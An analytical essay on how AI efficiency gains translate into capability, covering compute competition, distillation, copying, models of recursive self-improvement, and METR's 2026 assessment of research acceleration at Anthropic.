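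Amodei wrote that only a company's financial resources limit how much it reinvests. For leading companies, however, other limits may be tighter. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as a test case and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the first thing to stop compute growth.

Serving customers competes with training for the chips that a company already has. Anthropic says in its filing that demand has consistently exceeded its compute. In the first half of 2026 it earned $16.3 billion in revenue and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, or almost $7 of revenue for each dollar. Such returns are a reason to use any chips that a saving frees to serve customers, because a better model earns nothing until it is finished. Anthropic has mostly not done this, since at most 27% of its compute budget went to serving customers. A company's own researchers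 also compete for chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers was doubling roughly every month in autumn 2026.

Some savings go to customers as lower prices. In July 2026, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI all released models whose main selling point was low cost, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI, Meta, SpaceXAI compete for more cost-efficient AI models* (2026). Business customers had begun to complain about their bills. Two months later, Anthropic said that its Opus 5.5 model cost about 40% less per task than Opus 5. These savings come mainly from running models rather than training them.

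### Competing with a tenth of the compute

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI doubts that efficiency can make up for a gap that large, because a method that helps every company equally doesn't narrow the gap. Companies this far behind need methods that help them more than they help the leaders.

To overtake the leaders, a smaller company would have to discover better methods faster than they do. Scarce compute pushes it to economise and to try riskier ideas, since it loses less when a training run fails. But testing ideas also takes compute, and the leaders can pay more for talent. OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Transformers, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI.

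Copying an advance is easier than making it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several companies had reasoning models within months of the release of OpenAI's o1. But those who copy still have to work out the details and then train a model, which might take three months, and the leader keeps improving in the meantime.

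Distillation, or training on the outputs of the leaders' models, gives smaller companies the biggest relative advantage, though the evidence is patchy. Olmo 3, an open model, outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one of the methods it used. In head-to-head votes, people preferred GPT-5 to the much cheaper GPT-5-mini only 56% of the time. Much smaller models lose more. R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, while distilled models with 32 billion and 1.5 billion parameters scored 62.1% and 33.8%. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can make up for a several-fold shortage of compute but not a tenfold one, except in narrow subjects.

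The actual gap between models is consistent with that guess. Open models, many from Chinese companies with less compute, trailed the best closed models by four months in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The frontier advances 14 ECI points a year, so four months is just under 5 points. If ten times the effective compute adds 7 to 15 points, that gap corresponds to having between a fifth and a half of the leaders' effective compute. The comparison is loose because the gap in training compute between open and closed models is often smaller than the gap in total budgets.

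Epoch AI doesn't rule out a breakthrough big enough to put a smaller company ahead. That company's lead would be short unless the breakthrough was hard for the current leaders to copy.

### When rivals copy the method

In the earlier example, two developers have scores of 120 and 130. If the large one discovers the tenfold saving and keeps it secret, it reaches 140 and leads by 20 points. When the small developer copies the method, it reaches 130 and the lead shrinks to 10 points, but the best score is still 140.

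Now suppose the small developer makes the discovery. Its score rises to 130, matching the large developer's, so the best available score doesn't change. The best score rises to 140 only when the large developer copies the method. Amodei thought American and Chinese companies would soon use DeepSeek's innovations this way, in training runs costing billions of dollars. An efficient method from a small company can therefore raise the best available ability more once larger rivals adopt it.

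Copying also saves a company much of the cost of research. If only a tenth of OpenAI's research compute goes into final runs, a rival that knew exactly what worked could in principle reproduce the results for about a tenth of the cost. Followers should then need fewer experiments and spend a larger share of their budgets on final runs. Denain and Wu find that MiniMax's share of 22.6% fits this prediction, but Z.ai's share of 12.3% doesn't. Excluding video models also lowers MiniMax's share to about 12%, although that adjustment understates it. Three companies are too few to confirm or reject the prediction.

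Fast copying could make leading developers more or less willing to reinvest. If rivals can match a new model in four months, its developer has little time to charge a premium for it. But a developer that stopped improving would soon be selling the same thing as cheaper competitors. One response is secrecy. OpenAI published the design and training methods of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing about those of GPT-4 in 2023. The growth in research spending since DeepSeek's release suggests that, so far, the pressure to stay ahead has outweighed the fear of being copied.

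## What forecasts of self-accelerating AI research assume

Developers have put much of what they save through efficiency gains into the search for better models, and AI systems now help with that search. If a more efficient method makes models more capable, and more capable models find the next method sooner, progress could speed itself up. This process is called recursive self-improvement, or a software intelligence explosion if it becomes very fast without needing more chips.

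How much capability an efficiency gain produces matters most in forecasts of self-accelerating research, because the process depends on that step repeatedly. A forecaster who assumes that ten times the efficiency gives ten times the research will make a very different prediction from one who assumes three or four times as much.

### How strong the feedback has to be

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a September 2026 paper by a team led by Tom Cunningham of METR, works out the conditions under which progress would keep accelerating with no growth in staff or compute. It begins with a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones, in which past discoveries affect how fast researchers make new ones.

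Suppose an efficiency index stands at 100 and researchers add 50 in a year, a growth rate of 50%. Once the index reaches 200, the same researchers must add 100 a year to keep growth at 50%. If they add only 71, because they have already made the easy discoveries, growth slows to 35%. Growth speeds up by itself only if they add more than 100, which means the yearly addition must have an elasticity above 1 with respect to the existing level. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, this elasticity is well below 1, so keeping growth steady takes more and more research.

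AI adds another kind of feedback, since higher efficiency makes models more capable and the models do some of the research. Cunningham's team add the two effects together and rearrange the result into a condition with three factors:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

Each factor is an elasticity. The return to research is the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%, after allowing for discoveries getting harder. Research effort combines human staff, compute for experiments, and compute for running AI systems that do research.

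Automating all AI research would not be enough to meet the condition, because discoveries could get harder faster than the AI gets better at making them.

### Where the 15% threshold comes from

The team uses estimates that training efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the return to research is about 1. To estimate how capability responds to efficiency, they use the slope for compute, which is 6.5 ECI points per natural-log unit. The remaining unknown is how much each extra ECI point raises research effort. For AI research to accelerate itself, that increase must be more than about 15% (1/6.5).

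The team roughly estimates the actual figure at 9% per ECI point, based on the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's engineers reported, spread over a rise of 16 points (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Meeting the threshold would have required productivity to rise more than ninefold over the same 16 points.

Even 9% is probably too high. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, doubts the size of the reported gain because METR once found that programmers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. Greenblatt is also sceptical. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he writes that he would expect powerful AI substantially sooner if he learned that the gain was much larger than he thinks. Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) infers that coding agents at least doubled researchers' output, because Anthropic's staff merged eight times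 as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Some of his colleagues disagree.

Staff are also only one input to research. If labour and experimental compute mattered equally, a fourfold gain in labour would only double research effort, an increase of about 4% per ECI point.

The disputed estimates affect the threshold less than they appear to. If efficiency triples every year, at 6.5 ECI points per natural-log unit, better software adds about 7 points a year. Ho and colleagues found faster efficiency growth, sixfold a year, but a flatter slope, which also gives about 7 points. Either pair of estimates puts the threshold near 15%. Combining Epoch AI's guess of tenfold yearly growth with the 6.5-point slope would cut the threshold to 7%, below the 9% estimate. But software would then be adding 15 points a year, slightly more than the best ECI score has risen per year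 from all causes.

The team also estimate the missing factor another way. If developers divide their spending sensibly, the factor equals the share of research spending that goes on running AI models, multiplied by a measure of how readily better models can substitute for more copies. A 2023 study of trading training for inference puts that measure at about 0.15 to 0.3. To meet the condition, half of all research spending would have to go on running models if the measure is 0.3, and essentially all of it if the measure is 0.15. No developer publishes this share. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, but without the starting level, we can't tell how close that share is to half.

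### When efficiency can't replace compute

The calculation takes its slope from models trained with different amounts of compute, so it is valid only if a training method that is ten times as efficient has the same effect as ten times the compute.

This assumption fails for methods that save more in larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues' results imply that pretraining efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year at the leading developers' scale, where training runs were growing, but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If automated researchers had to work with a fixed amount of training compute, the lower rate might be more appropriate. Using it in the same formula raises the threshold from 15% to about 42%.

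*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also offers a reply. Researchers may have found methods that favour large training runs because they expected to do large runs. Nobody had much reason to look for methods that make the most of a fixed budget, and a developer short of compute could assign its AI researchers to look for them.

Progress could also accelerate for a while and then stop. If training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them, making that process 1,000 times more efficient reduces total compute by slightly less than half. Some methods also have a natural limit. For example, software that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its usage.

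METR saw diminishing returns in one experiment where AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. People working on the same problem kept finding improvements, at an estimated $2,500 in labour for each 1% gain in speed. The experiment covered one small, heavily optimised program, so it may be weak evidence about methods that nobody has looked for yet.

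### Getting better at research without getting better at everything

The feedback needs only the abilities that help AI find better methods. The team calls these narrow capabilities, and calls those that raise economic output broad capabilities. In their model, narrow capabilities can accelerate while broad ones improve at an ordinary pace.

It seems quite plausible that an AI could become much better at AI research without improving as much at work whose results are harder to check. A computer can measure whether a training program runs faster, so an AI can make thousands of attempts and keep what works. There is no comparable test of whether a business strategy is sound. Mathematics and programming would probably advance along with AI research, because their results are also easy to check. The gap with other work might close if the AI discovered something of general use, such as a way for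 models to learn from far fewer examples.

A tenfold efficiency gain found by an automated researcher could therefore be very useful in the next round of AI research but much less useful to an employer. Forecasts that use a single number for capability can't represent this difference.

### Eth and Davidson on returns to software research

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined the return to research in a 2025 report for Forethought. Their version of the argument depends mainly on the number of AI researchers. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* gives Davidson's reasoning that only a few dozen top researchers may be behind today's biggest innovations, and that a company with an AI as good as them could run thousands or millions of copies.

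Epoch AI explains how the course of self-accelerating research depends on the return to research. A return of 1 means that doubling the total research ever done doubles efficiency. If AI does all the research and the workforce grows in proportion to efficiency, each doubling of total research takes twice as much work as the one before, but the workforce is also twice as large.

| Return to research | Growth of workforce after each doubling of total research | Time the next doubling takes |
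|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 1.4 times as long |
| 1 | 2 times | The same |
| 2 | 4 times | Half as long |

If the return is above 1, each doubling comes faster than the last. Published estimates of the return fall on both sides of 1 and are very uncertain. Eth and Davidson point out that these estimates assume efficiency grows only threefold a year, so the true return could be higher.

The assumption that the workforce grows in proportion to efficiency replaces two of the three factors in the September 2026 condition. It is close to the strong form of the claim, but applies to research labour instead of capability. It is reasonable for the number of copies, but copies get cheaper to run when inference gets cheaper, which a saving in training doesn't guarantee. With the 9% estimate, a tenfold gain in training efficiency raises research effort less than fourfold, and the return would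 have to be about 1.8 for progress to keep accelerating.

Transformer describes Davidson's estimate as a possible "thousand-fold leap in capabilities" in a year. If that means a thousandfold gain in effective compute, it would add roughly 21 to 45 ECI points at the slopes measured so far, or about one to two times the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. That would be astonishing progress for one year, but "a thousandfold gain in capability" has no clear meaning.

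### Ho on training compute as a bottleneck

In a review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho finds opposing errors in the earlier forecasts. He thinks efficiency grows about tenfold a year, which should raise estimates of the return on research effort several-fold. But the same estimates credit research effort with gains that may have come from larger training runs, which would make the true return lower. As far as Ho knows, no forecast before his review accounted for this.

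Ho considers a software intelligence explosion less likely than he did before he studied the question. To keep accelerating progress with fixed training compute, AI researchers would have to find many methods that help at every scale, or a few that scale exceptionally well. Ho suspects that both are hard, since people would otherwise have found such methods already. He admits that this argument is weaker if the search is done by a data centre full of AI researchers more brilliant than any person.

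Ho's argument is also weaker if most progress comes from better data, because AI might be able to improve the tasks used in reinforcement learning without larger training runs. He gives about a 15% chance of progress as extreme as 100,000-fold in a year.

More capable models earn more money, which could ease the bottleneck by paying for more chips. Cunningham's team include this effect in an extended model but leave it out of their calibration because it works more slowly. Physical and political limits may slow it further. For example, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

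### Greenblatt's millionfold year

In a 2025 essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt's median forecast is that effective compute will grow by six orders of magnitude in the first year after AI research is fully automated, if the company goes as fast as possible. He considers research fully automated when a company could remove all but five or ten of its human researchers and lose less than 5% of its speed.

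A millionfold increase equals about five years of progress at the ordinary rate, which he puts at 15-fold a year. Five years at the recent rate of 14 points a year would add 70 points on the ECI. A millionfold increase is also six tenfold steps, which would add 42 to 90 points at 7 to 15 points each.

Greenblatt also estimates the effect on a hypothetical company that starts with 20,000 copies of an AI about as good as the tenth-best human researcher, each working at 50 times human speed. Faster thinking accounts for only a factor of five, and the rest comes from working around the clock, coordinating better, and switching to quicker models for easy work. In his estimate, the company has 20 million copies running at 200 times human speed a year later.

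Even here, a millionfold increase in effective compute raises the amount of labour only 4,000-fold, from the equivalent of one million researchers to four billion, and raises its quality by about 7 standard deviations on his conversion.

Greenblatt checks the quality figure with a separate calculation. Suppose AI takes two years to go from the level of a company's median researcher to that of its best few, a gap of about 3 standard deviations. Five years of progress would then cover 2.5 such gaps, or 7.5 standard deviations. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the two-year figure is only an example. Both calculations extend far past the best human, where nobody knows how much extra ability helps. He expects extra ability to keep helping at first in AI research, because the best researchers already achieve much more than typical ones.

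Ho gives a 15% chance to a 100,000-fold gain in a year, while Greenblatt thinks a gain ten times larger is about as likely as not. Much of the gap probably comes from how much progress each expects automated researchers to make without larger training runs.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Anthropic let METR check some of this against internal data, giving it access to unpublished benchmark scores, measurements of training efficiency and records of computing use, as well as about 15 employees. METR published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors.

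METR concludes that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. The main public evidence is the models' AECI scores, which have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to the conclusions quoted by thezvi, METR's researchers are confident that training compute did not start growing faster.

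CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports an estimate that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. AI mostly helped by assisting human researchers, and was not yet making highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but METR doesn't think they can explain why it has lasted.

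The material Anthropic removed includes the reasoning behind the 80%, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement. METR's team had some disagreements, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. The same article quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agrees with many of the conclusions but says "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the company's research.

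The AECI scores can also be read in other ways. In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a reader redrew METR's chart and found that a one-off jump with the Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, fits quite well. Two of the unreleased models also look like versions of models already on the chart, which would leave fewer independent data points. An acceleration of 1.63 times is still within METR's range, but if this reading is right, part of the apparent doubling would come from the one-off jump.

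Reasoning models also complicate the comparison. Epoch AI found that they brought a one-off jump as well as a faster trend. METR's earlier period already includes Anthropic's first reasoning models, so their arrival can't easily explain a change in October 2025, though later improvements in reinforcement learning might.

### From faster research to a more capable model

The faster trend on METR's chart is about 29 AECI points a year, compared with about 15 before. The rate of progress has roughly doubled, which doesn't mean that capability has doubled. Each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 7 to 15 points, so the extra 14 points a year are equivalent to one or two additional tenfold increases.

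*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) attributes the acceleration to training efficiency, because growth in training compute, which also contributes to progress, did not speed up. Efficiency therefore has to grow more than twice as fast to double the overall rate of progress. It would need to grow three times as fast if efficiency and compute had been contributing equally, or 2.5 times as fast if compute had contributed half as much as efficiency. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study, uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about AI's share.

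Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, making discoveries two to three times as fast takes the square of that speedup in labour, or about 4 to 9 times as much. Cotra raises this to roughly 10 times because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Staff using Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Their answers came from informal polls and interviews, so the close match with Cotra's figure may be luck.

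In this chain, making researchers ten times as productive only about doubles the usual yearly progress in capability.

METR's result is also compatible with feedback too weak to sustain itself. Suppose each 1% of extra progress leads to another 0.5%, then 0.25%, and so on. The total approaches 2%, so progress settles at twice its original rate. In this simple version of the model, feedback of strength p multiplies the rate by 1 / (1 − p). A doubling implies a strength of 0.5, and METR's range of 1.3 to 3 implies 0.23 to 0.67, if AI caused all of the speedup. The 9% estimate from September gives just under 0.6. Progress would keep accelerating without more staff or compute only if the strength reached 1.

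Staff reports don't show the feedback getting clearly stronger. The twelvefold figure is double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If each point raised productivity by 15%, the threshold, a doubling would take 4.5 points, or about eight weeks at the new pace. If the doubling took three or four months, each point raised productivity by 7% to 10%, about the same as the September estimate. But self-reports are too rough to rule out a change.

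The study weakens Ho's argument somewhat. Anthropic's progress sped up without faster growth in training compute, and METR found no significant bottleneck likely to stop further progress within a year. METR's researchers are not confident in the finding about bottlenecks, because their view changed several times as they received more information. Training compute was also still growing, so the study can't show what would happen if that growth stopped.

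### What forecasters made of it

Cotra thinks it is reasonable to assume by default that the feedback will strengthen as models improve and researchers hand over more of their work. She writes that simply extending the trend would bring superintelligence within a year. The result surprised some specialists. According to thezvi, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that in August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and experienced forecasters gave 8%.

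Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extended the trend in Anthropic's internal data on AI research. If the trend holds, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, and automation would plausibly be almost complete by the end of that year.

Such extrapolations could fail if good data runs short. Cunningham's team cite a 2025 essay, co-written by Ege Erdil, for the view that a shortage of high-quality data could hold AI back. If so, models could still have too few examples of much of the work that people do, even if automated researchers made training far more efficient.
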